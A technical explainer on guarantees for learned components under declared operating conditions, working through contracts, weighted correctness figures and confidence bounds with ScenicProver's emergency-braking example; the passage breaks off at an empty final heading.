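# Guarantees for learned components that hold only under declared conditions, and how they are averaged into one figure

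## What a guarantee for a declared domain says

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing as rules. A typical example is the network in a car that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image. Engineers often guarantee something about such a component only under conditions they have declared beforehand, such as dry weather, and treat all other conditions separately. They then have one result for the declared conditions and another for the rest, and anyone who wants a single figure for the component has to combine them.

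The guarantee is restricted to declared conditions because a learned component seldom has the same failure rate in all conditions. Part of the reason is physical. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), an international standard for describing where automated vehicles may operate, notes that weather can affect visibility, the sensors, the road surface and communications. Rain on the lens, for example, degrades the image before the network processes it. The other part is that training examples constrain a network's behaviour where they are dense, but give engineers little basis for predicting it elsewhere.

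The strength of such a guarantee can vary across the domain. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) studied networks that choose one of five advisories for an unmanned aircraft, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, based on five inputs such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both. They generated about 2.7 million inputs with known advisories, grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an advisory, and used a solver to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in the region around each group. The solver proved that it does for 125 regions. For 52 more, it could only rule out particular wrong advisories. The analysis also found inputs for which a network advised a strong right turn when there was no conflict.

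### Contracts

A contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about its behaviour when A is true. In one contract that Păsăreanu and colleagues proved, the assumption is that the five inputs, after scaling, lie within 0.28 of the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), where distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The guarantee is that the advisory will be "clear of conflict". The proof covers every point in that region, including untested ones, but does not cover a point at distance 0.29.

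For a vehicle, A and G usually concern a whole run rather than a single input. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for verifying systems with learned components, treats a run as a finite sequence of snapshots of the system and its surroundings, and expresses A and G as logical formulas about that sequence. In its emergency-braking example, the radar's maker guarantees accuracy only for vehicles of at least a certain width, the laser's maker guarantees it only when there is no rain or snow, and the camera network has no guarantee.

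Contracts let engineers reason about a system one part at a time. If a component meets G whenever A is true, and the rest of the system always makes A true, then the assembled system meets G. After retraining a network, engineers need to recheck only that network's contract. This works well when A concerns something that another component controls, such as the range of a signal. No component controls the weather, so when A concerns the weather, somebody has to find out how often A is false and what the component does then.

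### The declared domain

The conditions in A make up the component's declared domain. Inputs that satisfy A are in-domain and all others are out-of-domain. The closest established term is operational design domain (ODD), from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, whose current edition dates from April 2021. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the 2018 edition's definition: the conditions "under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to ...". A note adds restrictions of environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics.

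The idea of a declared domain also applies to drones, image classifiers and automatic emergency braking. J3016 does not cover automatic emergency braking, because such a system intervenes briefly rather than driving on a sustained basis.

ISO 34503 sets out how to write an operational design domain (ODD) with boundaries that people can check objectively. If a system copes only with light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the ODD has to include that limit and not just the word "rain". The standard separates the ODD, which specifies the system, from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions in which the vehicle will have to work. If the light-rain system goes into service in a city with cloudbursts, the cloudbursts are part of the target domain but outside the ODD, and the standard calls for additional measures against the risk.

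A component's domain can also be much narrower than the system's. A car may have to brake in snow even though the maker of its laser sensor doesn't guarantee that the sensor will work in snow. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the ODD to a single machine-learning constituent as well as to a complete AI-based system (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) has developers start from the operational domain of the whole system and derive an ODD for each layer. The paper describes this step as less well understood than its counterparts in conventional aircraft development.

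Behaviour outside the declared conditions also differs between a whole vehicle and one of its components. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to show that a complete autonomous vehicle detects when the defined conditions have ended and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by its own manoeuvre. A distance estimator on its own does neither. In snow it keeps returning estimates, many of them perhaps quite good, and the braking system keeps using them. Its performance outside the declared conditions is therefore worth measuring, even though the guarantee doesn't cover it.

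Out-of-domain inputs fall outside the declared conditions. They are easily confused with out-of-distribution inputs, which in machine learning commonly means inputs unlike the training data. Christensen and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for samples that are explicitly not part of the ODD, which causes little trouble in their work because they construct the ODD from collected data. When engineers write the domain by hand, an input can be one without the other. A network may have trained on thousands of snow scenes while its maker guarantees nothing for snow, so a snow scene is out-of-domain even though it resembles the training data. A wide lorry on a dry road may carry a mirrored load that appears nowhere in the training data, but the scene is still in-domain and the guarantee applies to it.

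### One figure from two

Correctness here means the probability that a component meets its guarantee on an input, or a run, drawn from a stated distribution. Write p_in for the correctness on in-domain inputs, p_out for the correctness on out-of-domain inputs, and w for the share of all inputs that are in-domain. Every input falls on one side or the other, so

overall correctness = w × p_in + (1 − w) × p_out.

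With more than two conditions the sum simply gets more terms, each condition's correctness multiplied by its share of use.

Suppose a distance estimator is within its error bound on 99.9% of inputs in ordinary weather but only 50% in snow, and that snow makes up 1% of driving. The overall correctness is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.994, or 99.4%. If the estimator did as well in snow as in ordinary weather, the figure would be 99.9%, only half a percentage point higher, and a buyer comparing two data sheets might overlook the difference.

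The overall failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about five in six failures now happen in snow. For someone who drives mainly in the mountains, the estimator will be wrong nearly half the time. A condition with a 1% share can lower the overall figure by at most one percentage point, even if the component fails there every time. A component that never fails elsewhere could therefore meet a requirement of 99% overall while being useless in snow.

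The shares w and 1 − w describe how the component is used, not the component itself. If snow makes up 20% of driving, the same estimator's overall figure is 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.5, or just under 90%. An overall figure therefore means little without the usage profile, which lists how often each condition occurs and is usually itself an estimate.

### When a contract holds without the guarantee

In the usual formal reading, "the contract holds with probability 95%" means that the implication "if A, then G" is true of a run with probability 95%, where A is the declared conditions and G is the guarantee. Vin and colleagues use this reading, as does most of the contract literature. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so every out-of-domain run counts as a success, even if the component fails badly on it. The 95% is therefore not the component's success rate in its declared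 domain, although it sounds like one.

Take a component for which 10% of inputs are in-domain, and suppose it violates its guarantee on half of those. The out-of-domain inputs contribute 90 percentage points of success automatically. The in-domain inputs that go well contribute another 5. The contract holds with probability 95%, and the correctness in the declared domain is 50%. In symbols, the if-then probability is

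(1 − w) + w × p_in,

whereas the in-domain correctness is the conditional probability p_in alone, that is, the probability of G given A.

The first number goes up when the domain shrinks. If the same component had a domain covering 1% of inputs and still failed on half of the inputs in that domain, its contract would hold 99.5% of the time. A manufacturer could therefore reach any target below 100% by declaring a smaller domain, without improving the component. The overall figure from the two-part formula does not have this defect, because it credits out-of-domain inputs with p_out instead of 1.

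The if-then reading is still useful for assigning responsibility, since a radar maker who promised accuracy for wide vehicles has not broken the promise when the radar misses a motorcycle. It also suits proofs, because if the implication is proved true of every possible run, no in-domain run can violate the guarantee, and p_in is also 1. The two probabilities can differ when the evidence is statistical. Vin and colleagues avoid this problem when they merge an in-domain result with an out-of-domain one, because their rule evaluates the in-domain contract only on in-domain runs, where A is always true and the if-then probability equals p_in.

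A reader who has only the if-then figure can still recover the other one, provided that w is known:

p_in = 1 − (1 − if-then probability) / w.

For the component above, this gives 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Without w, the 95% figure is compatible with any in-domain correctness from 0% to 95%.

### Lower bounds and confidence

Engineers can't observe p_in or p_out directly, so they estimate them from the share of test runs that succeed. If 99 of 100 runs meet the guarantee, the natural estimate is 99%, but a somewhat worse component could have produced the same result by chance. For a safety argument, a lower bound is more useful. This is a value that the true correctness reaches or exceeds unless the test results were unusually lucky.

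The standard way to obtain a lower bound on correctness, which Vin and colleagues also use, goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. If k of n independent runs succeed, the method calculates how likely at least k successes would be for each possible value of the true correctness. This probability rises with correctness, and the value at which it reaches 5% is the lower bound at 95% confidence. A component with lower correctness would produce so good a result less than one time in twenty. The method is called one-sided because it gives no upper bound.

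Confidence is a property of the procedure. If many teams tested many components this way, at least 95% of their lower bounds would be true. Confidence is a separate number from correctness, and a full claim includes both, as in "at least 97% correct, with 95% confidence".

When all n runs succeed, the calculation shrinks to one line. A component with correctness p succeeds n times in a row with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for p gives

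lower bound = (1 − confidence)^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Lower bound at 95% confidence | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.05% | 93.33% |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 99.31% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.93% |

If all n test runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by n at 95% confidence, so each additional decimal place in the guarantee takes ten times as many runs. No number of runs brings the lower bound on the success rate to 100%. A single failure lowers that bound considerably in a short series. With 100 runs, it drops from 97.05% if all succeed to about 95.3% if one fails.

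The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the runs. When the runs come from a simulator, the bound covers only the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and road to future work. Similarly, a bound for the declared domain must be based on runs inside that domain. Suppose engineers draw 1,000 runs from all conditions together, 100 of them are in-domain, and none violates the contract. Under the if-then reading, the out-of-domain runs also count as successes, so there are 1,000 successes and the lower bound is 99.70% at 95% confidence. But only the 100 in-domain runs tested the guarantee, and they give a lower bound for p_in of 97.05%. The tests are therefore compatible with an in-domain failure rate of about 3%, ten times what the first figure suggests.

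## Emergency braking: a distance guarantee for dry weather and wide vehicles

An automatic emergency braking system measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and brakes when the gap becomes dangerous. Vin and colleagues demonstrate ScenicProver on a simplified version. In their example, a regulator requires the car to stay at least 5 metres from the vehicle in front in a set percentage of cases, with a set level of confidence. Suppliers guarantee the car's radar and laser sensors, but the car maker has no guarantee for the camera network, though it expects the network to work well. The maker can still guarantee the distance estimate in dry weather behind wide vehicles, because of the way the system combines the three readings.

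### The braking system

The perception system estimates the gap, the control system turns the estimate into a throttle signal, and the actuator accelerates or brakes the car. Inside the perception system, three sensors each supply a distance, and a small fourth component outputs the median.

The control system contains an ordinary controller, which is designed to keep a set distance to the vehicle ahead, and a safety filter that can override it. Vin and colleagues prove nothing about the ordinary controller. The filter replaces the controller's signal with full braking whenever the estimated gap is no larger than a danger threshold plus 0.1 m. The extra 0.1 m matches the largest error the perception contract permits, so when the true gap has shrunk to the threshold, even an estimate that is 0.1 m too high triggers the brakes.

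The threshold depends on the car's speed, and has to do so strongly, because a faster car needs much more distance to stop. Full braking reduces the speed by 0.9 per time step until the car stands still. In the contracts, the next gap is the current gap minus the relative speed, so a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 5.4, the highest speed allowed, covers 5.4 m in the first step. It covers 5.4 + 4.5 + 3.6 + 2.7 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 18.9 m before it stops. At half that initial speed, it covers only 5.4 m.

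The contract for the whole car also assumes that the car starts from rest with a sufficient gap and stays in a lane. Neither vehicle may exceed the top speed, gain more than 0.5 in speed per step or lose more than 0.9. A lorry that hits a bridge pier and stops dead loses speed faster than that, so the contract does not cover the car behind it.

The radar and the laser are both guaranteed to read within 0.1 m of the true gap at every time step with a vehicle ahead, but under different assumptions. The radar's contract assumes that the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, which excludes motorcycles and many small cars. The laser's contract assumes weather class 0 or 1. Vin and colleagues say that the laser's guarantee applies when the air is free of particles such as rain and snow, so these are presumably the dry classes. The contract gives only the class numbers, so it is unclear how the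 example treats fog.

The words "at every time step" make the guarantee strict. If the reading is off by 0.11 m at one step in a thousand-step run, the whole run counts as a failure.

The simulator sets the weather and vehicle width before each run, so ScenicProver can check immediately whether the run is in-domain. A car on the road would have to determine both from its sensors.

### Why two good readings are enough

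Suppose the true gap is 30 m, an acceptable estimate lies between 29.9 m and 30.1 m, and two of the three readings are in that interval. The middle reading must then be in the interval. If it were above 30.1 m, the highest reading would be too, leaving at most one reading inside instead of two. If it were below 29.9 m, the lowest reading would be too, again leaving at most one inside.

In the declared domain, the radar and the laser both give accurate distances, for example 30.05 m and 29.94 m. If the camera network is badly wrong and returns 80 m, the median of the three readings is 30.05 m. If it returns 12 m, the median is 29.94 m. An average would be far off in both cases, at about 46.7 m and 24.0 m.

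The median equals the camera's reading when that reading lies between the radar's and the laser's, and otherwise equals whichever of those two is nearer to it. The camera's reading can therefore shift the median only within the range between the other two readings. When the radar and laser are both accurate, that range is at most 0.2 m wide and lies entirely within the permitted error. This argument uses no probabilities and holds even if the camera is broken.

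Both suppliers' assumptions must be true at once, so the perception system's declared domain is the overlap where the weather class is 0 or 1 and the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide. In the example, this overlap makes up 35% of the conditions.

In dry weather behind a wide vehicle, the radar alone would have met the same bound as the median. It would also have met it behind a wide lorry in snow, where the median has no guarantee because the laser may fail and the camera may be wrong as well. A system that could reliably recognise each condition could use the radar behind wide vehicles and the laser in dry weather, and its guarantee would hold whenever at least one supplier's guarantee applies. The median's guarantee covers fewer situations, but the car can use the median without detecting the weather or the width of the vehicle ahead.

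There is a discrepancy in how the paper writes the median down. For three numbers a, b and c, the median is the smallest of the three pairwise maxima:

median = min(max(a, b), max(a, c), max(b, c)).

The contract for the median filter, as the paper's appendix prints it, has max(dist1, dist2) twice and lacks max(dist1, dist3). Taken literally, it computes

max(dist2, min(dist1, dist3)).

This agrees with the median unless dist2 is the largest of the three readings, in which case the formula returns dist2. The effect depends on which sensor dist2 is, and the appendix doesn't give the order. If it were the camera, the formula would return a reading of 80 m and the in-domain guarantee would be false. That guarantee has a machine-checked proof, so dist2 is presumably the laser or the radar. If it is the laser, the formula and the median give the same output throughout this example, because the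 simulated laser errs only downwards. If it is the radar, the in-domain guarantee is still true, but outside the domain every radar reading that is too high would become the system's estimate. The duplicate may be a slip, since the main text describes the component as a median.

### What is proof and what is assumption

The case for the whole car draws on evidence of quite different strength.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
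|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 0.1 m if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumption, taken as certain |
| Laser | Within 0.1 m in weather classes 0 and 1 | Assumption, taken as certain |
| Speedometer | Shows the exact speed | Assumption, taken as certain |
| Median filter | Output follows the stated formula | Proof in Lean 4 |
| Perception system, in-domain | Within 0.1 m | Proof in Lean 4 from the radar, laser and filter contracts |
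| Perception system, out-of-domain | Within 0.1 m | Simulation |
| Safety filter | Full braking at or below the threshold plus 0.1 m | Proof in Lean 4 |
| Actuator | Full braking lowers the speed by 0.9 per step, or to zero | Assumption, at least 99% probable with 99.9% confidence |

Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. ScenicProver translates the code of the median filter and the safety filter into Lean, so the proof concerns the code itself rather than a description of it. The translation works for only a small part of the Scenic language, mainly arithmetic and functions such as minimum and maximum. Vin and colleagues accept this restriction because Scenic components can otherwise contain any Python code, whose meaning would be very hard to formalise.

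The in-domain proof for the perception system works on contracts instead of code. Pacti, a program for calculating with contracts, handles many of the steps that combine the contracts of the parts into a contract for the whole. Where it can't complete a step, the user supplies a Lean proof. The proof has to show that the contracts of the radar, the laser and the median filter together imply that the output is accurate to within 0.1 m at every step if the weather class is 0 or 1 and the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide. This is the median argument applied to a whole run.

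Reasoning from the components to the whole car is harder because speeds and gaps change over time. *LeanLTL*, by Vin, Miller and Fremont, describes the Lean library that makes such proofs possible. Its example is a distance that, at every step, is zero or falls by at least 1. This distance will clearly be below 100 eventually, but standard temporal logic, the usual language for statements such as "always" and "eventually", can't derive this because it treats "the distance is below 100" as an indivisible statement that is either true or false. The library allows arithmetic inside the temporal formulas. A typical proof that something is always true then uses induction over time, showing that it is true at the first step and that if it is true at one step, it is also true at the next.

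A fully automatic prover would not be enough for the braking system, because the proof for the whole car needs nonlinear arithmetic, in which variables may be multiplied together. No general procedure can decide all such statements. A person therefore has to work out the proof, and some of the braking proofs run to more than 700 lines, according to Vin, Miller and Fremont's slides on *LeanLTL*.

The Lean proofs are long, but they establish only that the perception system is accurate if the suppliers' promises are true. Vin and colleagues assume that these promises always hold, and justify this by supposing that the sensors meet the regulations that apply to them. ScenicProver would also accept a promise that holds with a stated probability, as it does for the brakes. When it combines contracts, it adds their probabilities of failure, which covers the worst case, where the failures never coincide.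 If each supplier's promise held in only 99% of in-domain runs, the guarantee for the distance estimate would fall from certainty to 98%.

The 99% for the actuator is a placeholder for tests that the car maker would run separately. It also limits the guarantee for the whole car. Even in dry weather behind a wide vehicle, with every distance estimate correct, the lower bound on the probability of keeping more than 5 m away is 99%.

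### Earlier contracts for neural networks

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu used contracts in 2018 to verify systems with neural networks, but their contracts describe the network itself. Each applies only in a region of inputs where a solver has shown that the network behaves predictably.

The method suits a network with five numerical inputs. A camera image can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and a small region around one photograph consists mainly of slightly altered copies of it. No such region corresponds to "dry weather", which includes photographs that differ in nearly every pixel. Vin and colleagues define their domain by conditions outside the car, which is possible because their proof doesn't rely on analyzing the camera network's internals.

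This matters when the network changes. After retraining, the proofs for the regions of the 2018 network would no longer apply, and the solver would have to run again. In the braking system, the car maker could replace the camera network every week and the in-domain guarantee would remain valid. Only the out-of-domain results would need new tests. The drawbacks are that the in-domain guarantee gives no information about the learned component, and that the car needs two other sensors whose suppliers are willing to guarantee some aspect of their performance.

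A third approach starts from the controller. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra, 2023), which Vin and colleagues cite as related work, uses contracts that describe which errors in an estimate leave the system safe when the controller acts on that estimate. Its algorithms learn these contracts from a finite set of images, which leaves the question of how well a contract fits images outside that set.

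The braking example shows why one might want to derive the permitted error from the controller. Vin and colleagues fix it at 0.1 m in both directions, for every gap and speed. With 80 m of free road, an error of 3 m would hardly matter. Only overestimates of the gap threaten the 5 m requirement, because an underestimate just makes the car brake early, though that may annoy or endanger the driver behind. A contract derived from the controller could allow larger errors in these cases, and the perception system would probably satisfy it more often. But the fixed bound is much easier to state, and it lets the suppliers' promises and the perception contract use the same number.

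### What the median returns outside the domain

When the suppliers' promises no longer apply, the result depends on how the sensors fail. The simulated radar sometimes overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and does so more often for narrower vehicles. The simulated laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow. The simulated camera returns the true distance plus a small random error from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

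This description is enough to work out what a true median would return. Vin and colleagues do not break down their test failures by sensor, so the table is inferred from their account of the design.

| Conditions | Possible failures | Median when they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, wide vehicle | None | Within 0.1 m of the truth |
| Dry, narrow vehicle | Radar too high | The larger of the laser and camera readings |
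| Rain or snow, wide vehicle | Laser too low | The smaller of the radar and camera readings |
| Rain or snow, narrow vehicle | Radar too high and laser too low | The camera reading |

With a motorcycle 30 m ahead in snow, the radar might return 45 m, the laser 12 m and the camera 30.02 m. The system returns the median, 30.02 m. This is right even though only the camera is accurate, because the other two readings err in opposite directions. If the camera returned 38 m, the system would too. The range over which the camera can move the estimate has grown from at most 0.2 m to 33 m, and the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the camera, the one component without a guarantee.

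When only the radar or the laser fails, a camera error can make the median wrong in only one direction. Behind a motorcycle on a dry road, where the radar reads too high, the laser's accurate reading keeps the median from being too low. If the camera also reads too high, the median will be too high and the car will brake too late, which is the more dangerous error. Behind a wide lorry in snow, the radar keeps the median from being too high, so a camera error can only make the car brake too early. Both errors are failures under the perception contract.

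The simulation is set up so that the radar and laser fail in opposite directions, which favours the median. If the radar returned 45 m and the laser 40 m, the median would be 40 m, which is 10 m too high, even with a perfect camera. As the paper describes the sensors, this combination cannot occur in the tests. A car maker would need evidence from the real sensors that it is rare on the road.

The camera model also makes the task easier than it would be for a trained network. The experiment uses no neural network, and the component that represents the learned part of the system receives the true distance and adds noise. The amount of noise matters a great deal, because one excessive error makes a run violate the contract. Suppose that the radar and laser both fail throughout a run of 100 steps and that the camera's errors are independent from step to step. With a standard deviation of 5 cm,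 the error exceeds 0.1 m at about 4.6% of steps, and about 99% of such runs violate the contract, compared with fewer than 1% when the standard deviation is 2.5 cm.

A trained network can also be wrong in other ways. If it misjudges the size of an unusual trailer, it may be off by several metres in frame after frame. Its errors are also likely to grow in rain and snow, which blur the image and disturb the laser at the same time. As the paper describes it, the camera's noise does not vary with the weather, so the camera stays accurate in the same conditions where the median depends on it. Vin and colleagues chose artificial sensors for simplicity, and note that ScenicProver can work with realistic ones from any simulator compatible with Scenic. With a real network, the in-domain proof would hold unchanged as long as the suppliers' promises were true, but the out-of-domain results might be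 very different.

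## Emergency braking: combining two partial results into one figure

When the car is behind a wide vehicle in dry weather, the car maker has a proof that the distance estimate is accurate if the suppliers keep their promises. For all other conditions, it has only test results. The regulator wants one percentage for the car. Vin and colleagues combine the two results with an operation they call the weak merge. This operation is new, while ScenicProver's other contract operations come from earlier literature.

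### The weak merge

The in-domain contract has assumption A1 and guarantee G1, and the out-of-domain contract has assumption A2 and guarantee G2. Their weak merge has the assumption "A1 or A2" and the guarantee "G1 or G2". If at least one assumption holds for a run, the run must meet at least one guarantee, but not necessarily the one from the same contract.

In the braking example, A1 is dry weather with a wide vehicle ahead, and A2 is the negation of A1. G1 and G2 are the same guarantee, an error of at most 0.1 m. "A1 or A2" is therefore always true and "G1 or G2" is just G1, so the two contracts merge without loss into one that guarantees an estimate within 0.1 m in all conditions.

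Merging two different guarantees would weaken the stricter one. Suppose the engineers could guarantee an error of at most 0.1 m inside the domain but only 1 m outside it. The merged contract would guarantee only the 1 m limit, so it would permit an error of 0.8 m on a dry road, which the in-domain contract forbids. The safety filter allows for an error of only 0.1 m, so it could not rely on the merged contract.

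Two older operations, conjunction and strong merging, avoid this loss, at least in theory. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines both. Conjunction ties each guarantee to its own assumption. Strong merging is for requirements that engineers must enforce at the same time, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it the same way.

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Result for the braking example |
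|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | A1 or A2 | G1 whenever A1 is true, and G2 whenever A2 is true | Accurate in all conditions |
| Strong merge | A1 and A2 | G1 and G2 | Empty, because no run is both in-domain and out-of-domain |
| Weak merge | A1 or A2 | G1 or G2 | Accurate in all conditions |

Conjunction and the weak merge produce the same contract in this example, and ScenicProver's printed report labels the step "Conjunction Result". Vin and colleagues introduce the weak merge because a weaker contract takes less effort to prove and can hold with a higher probability. Neither advantage matters here because the merged contract is no weaker, but the way the tool calculates the probability does matter.

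### Deriving the bound

Let p1 be a lower bound on the correctness of in-domain runs, p2 a lower bound on the correctness of out-of-domain runs, and P(A1) the share of runs that are in-domain. The merged contract then holds with a probability of at least

p1 × P(A1) + p2 × (1 − P(A1)).

This is the weighted average from the two-part formula, with lower bounds in place of the true values. The derivation sorts the runs by whether A1 is true. If A1 is true and the run meets the first contract, then G1 is true and the run also meets the merged contract. Such runs have a probability of at least p1 × P(A1). If A1 is false and the run meets the second contract, then either A2 and G2 are both true, or A2 is also false and the merged contract requires nothing. In both cases the run meets the merged contract, and these runs have a probability of at least p2 × (1 − P(A1)). No run is in both groups,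 so the two probabilities add.

A run that satisfies neither assumption counts as a success whatever the component does. Suppose A1 is sunshine, A2 is rain, and 10% of all runs are foggy. The foggy runs can then inflate the figure by up to ten percentage points. This cannot happen in the braking example, because A2 covers every case that A1 leaves out.

The paper's appendix proves the rule differently, but starts from the false claim that any run which meets either of the two contracts also meets the merged one. Suppose the estimate is 1 m off in a run on a dry road behind a wide vehicle. This run meets the out-of-domain contract, because that contract's assumption is false, but it does not meet the merged contract. In the braking example every run makes one of the two assumptions false, so if the claim were true, every run would meet the merged contract and no testing would be needed. The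 rule itself is still correct, because the derivation by cases doesn't use the claim.

If both p1 and p2 come from tests, either bound may be wrong. Vin and colleagues assume that the evidence for each is independent, so the confidences multiply. If each bound has 99.9% confidence, both are true with 99.8% confidence. The independence assumption makes almost no difference at this level. Without it, one can add the two 0.1% chances of error and still get 99.8%. If each bound has 90% confidence, multiplying gives 81% and adding the errors gives 80%.

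A proof that the checker accepts has a correctness of 1 and a confidence of 1. When p1 comes from a proof, the merged figure therefore has the same confidence as the out-of-domain tests.

### Counting in-domain runs as passes

The formula needs a value for P(A1), which engineers may not know. ScenicProver uses a counting procedure that works without it, as long as one of the two contracts has a proof.

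The tool first checks the proof, and if the proof fails, it returns a count of zero. It then draws runs from the program that describes all conditions. If a run is in-domain, which can be determined at the start, the tool records a pass without simulating it. Otherwise it simulates the run and checks the distance estimate at every step. It then adds up both kinds of passes and applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the total.

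The in-domain share affects the bound through the sample. If about a third of the sampled runs are in-domain, that third passes automatically. The bound also allows for the possibility that the sample contained unusually many in-domain runs.

Only the conditions that distinguish the two contracts have to be visible at the start of a run. Both contracts could also share an assumption whose truth becomes clear only during the run, such as that the vehicle ahead never exceeds a certain speed. If that assumption turns out to be false, the merged contract requires nothing of the run, so the recorded pass is still correct.

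The tool's printed report gives the counts for the out-of-domain runs and for all runs together. Subtraction gives the in-domain column.

| | Out-of-domain | In-domain | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs drawn | 4,177 | 2,152 | 6,329 |
| Rejected | 534 | 276 | 810 |
| Passes | 3,446 | 1,876 | 5,322 |
| Failures | 197 | 0 | 197 |
| Share of passes | 94.59% | 100% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound at 99.9% confidence | 93.34% | 100%, by proof | 95.59% |

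The rates exclude rejected runs, so the overall pass rate is 5,322 out of 5,519. The paper does not explain why the tool rejects runs, or how it rejected 276 that did not need to be simulated. Since 12.8% of the runs in each group were rejected, excluding them hardly changes the groups' relative sizes.

In-domain runs make up 34.0% of those counted. Vin and colleagues give the in-domain share as 35%, and a sample of this size can easily be one percentage point off. The weighted formula yields nearly the same bound as the counting procedure. It gives 95.6% with a share of 34.0% (0.340 × 1 + 0.660 × 0.9334) and 95.7% with a share of 35%.

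The simulations took eight hours, or about seven seconds per out-of-domain run. At that speed, simulating the 2,152 in-domain runs would have taken about four more hours.

### From the distance estimate to the whole car

The 95.59% is for the distance estimate. ScenicProver combines it with the contracts for the speedometer, the control system and the actuator to get a figure for the car. Of these three, only the actuator's contract lowers the figure, because it has an assumed correctness of at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence.

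Adding the failure probabilities, a rule known as the union bound, gives at most 4.41% for the estimate plus at most 1% for the actuator, or 5.41% together. That leaves

0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459,

or 94.59%, with a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, which is 99.8%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the result would be 94.63%, so the caution costs very little.

The printed report now gives 94.59% for two different quantities. One is the observed share of out-of-domain runs in which the distance estimate was accurate (3,446 out of 3,643). This rate concerns only the perception system. The other is a lower bound on the probability that the whole car keeps its distance, over all conditions. The two figures agree to two decimal places by coincidence.

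The car's figure is also an if-then probability, so runs that break the contract's assumptions about speed and braking count as successes even if the car hits the vehicle ahead. The printed report doesn't include how often these assumptions are false.

### Eight hours of testing with and without the split

For comparison, Vin and colleagues also tested the perception system without dividing the conditions. In eight hours they obtained 3,374 passes and 220 failures, which is 93.88% correct, with a lower bound of 92.55%. After the 1% for the actuator, the bound for the car is 91.55%. They report the bound for the car after different amounts of testing:

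| Minutes of testing | Without the split | With the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 5 | 77.17% | 87.59% |
| 15 | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 30 | 87.08% | 93.17% |
| 60 | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 120 | 91.00% | 93.94% |
| 240 | 91.12% | 94.11% |
| 480 | 91.55% | 94.59% |

With the split, fifteen minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without it.

The first row is based on only a few runs. Ten passes in ten runs give a lower bound of 0.001^(1/10), or 50.12%, and subtracting one point for the actuator gives the 49.12% in the table. The 27.87% corresponds to seven passes in eight runs. If the eighth run had also passed, the figure would have been 41.2%.

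Between 15 and 60 minutes, the bound with the split fell slightly. This can happen when the later runs contain more failures than the earlier ones. A car maker has to set the test length beforehand, because the stated confidence would no longer be correct if the maker watched the bound and stopped at a favourable moment.

The difference after eight hours is harder to explain. Both tests estimate how often the perception system is accurate over all conditions. Splitting the runs saves work but doesn't change the system, so the observed rates should be similar, but they are 96.43% and 93.88%.

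If the in-domain guarantee is true in the simulator, about 66% of the 3,594 runs counted in the undivided test would be out-of-domain. At the 5.41% failure rate from the split test, those runs should have produced about 128 failures, but there were 220. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even at 99.9% confidence, an upper bound on correctness from the undivided test is about 95.0%, below the split test's lower bound of 95.59%.

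Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes fails to meet its supplier's guarantee. The paper doesn't state, for example, that the radar's chance of failure is zero for vehicles at least 1.8 m wide. But to account for the extra failures, about 7.5% of in-domain runs would have to fail. That is a higher rate than for out-of-domain runs, and it is hard to reconcile with the description of the sensors. The two tests may also have differed in some other way, although both printed reports list the same scenario file with the same hash, a fingerprint of its contents. Vin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

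If the undivided test had observed the same rate as the split one, its lower bound for the perception system would have been about 95.4%. The split would then have gained about 0.2 percentage points, rather than three, after eight hours. It would still save simulation time, but the comparison of 94.59% with 91.55% is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

The split test could not have revealed an in-domain failure, because the counting procedure counts in-domain runs as passes on the basis of the proof, and the proof relies on the suppliers' promises. Simulating 100 in-domain runs would take about twelve minutes, and if the true failure rate were 7.5%, at least one run would almost certainly fail. This seems a sensible check before counting such runs as passes.

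According to the printed report, the undivided test also examined only the perception system, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system "as a monolith". The figure for the car came from the same proofs and the same 99% for the actuator. Neither test directly checked whether the car stays more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead.

Testing the whole car directly might have given a much higher figure, because a single slightly wrong estimate is enough to break the perception contract but will rarely bring the car within 5 m of anything. If the car had kept its distance in all 3,594 runs, the lower bound would have been 99.83% at 99.8% confidence. The maker would have to repeat such a test after changing any part of the car, and the result would depend on how well the simulator models the brakes. But the example doesn't show that splitting the car into components gives a stronger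 figure than testing the whole car.

### Where the failures could be

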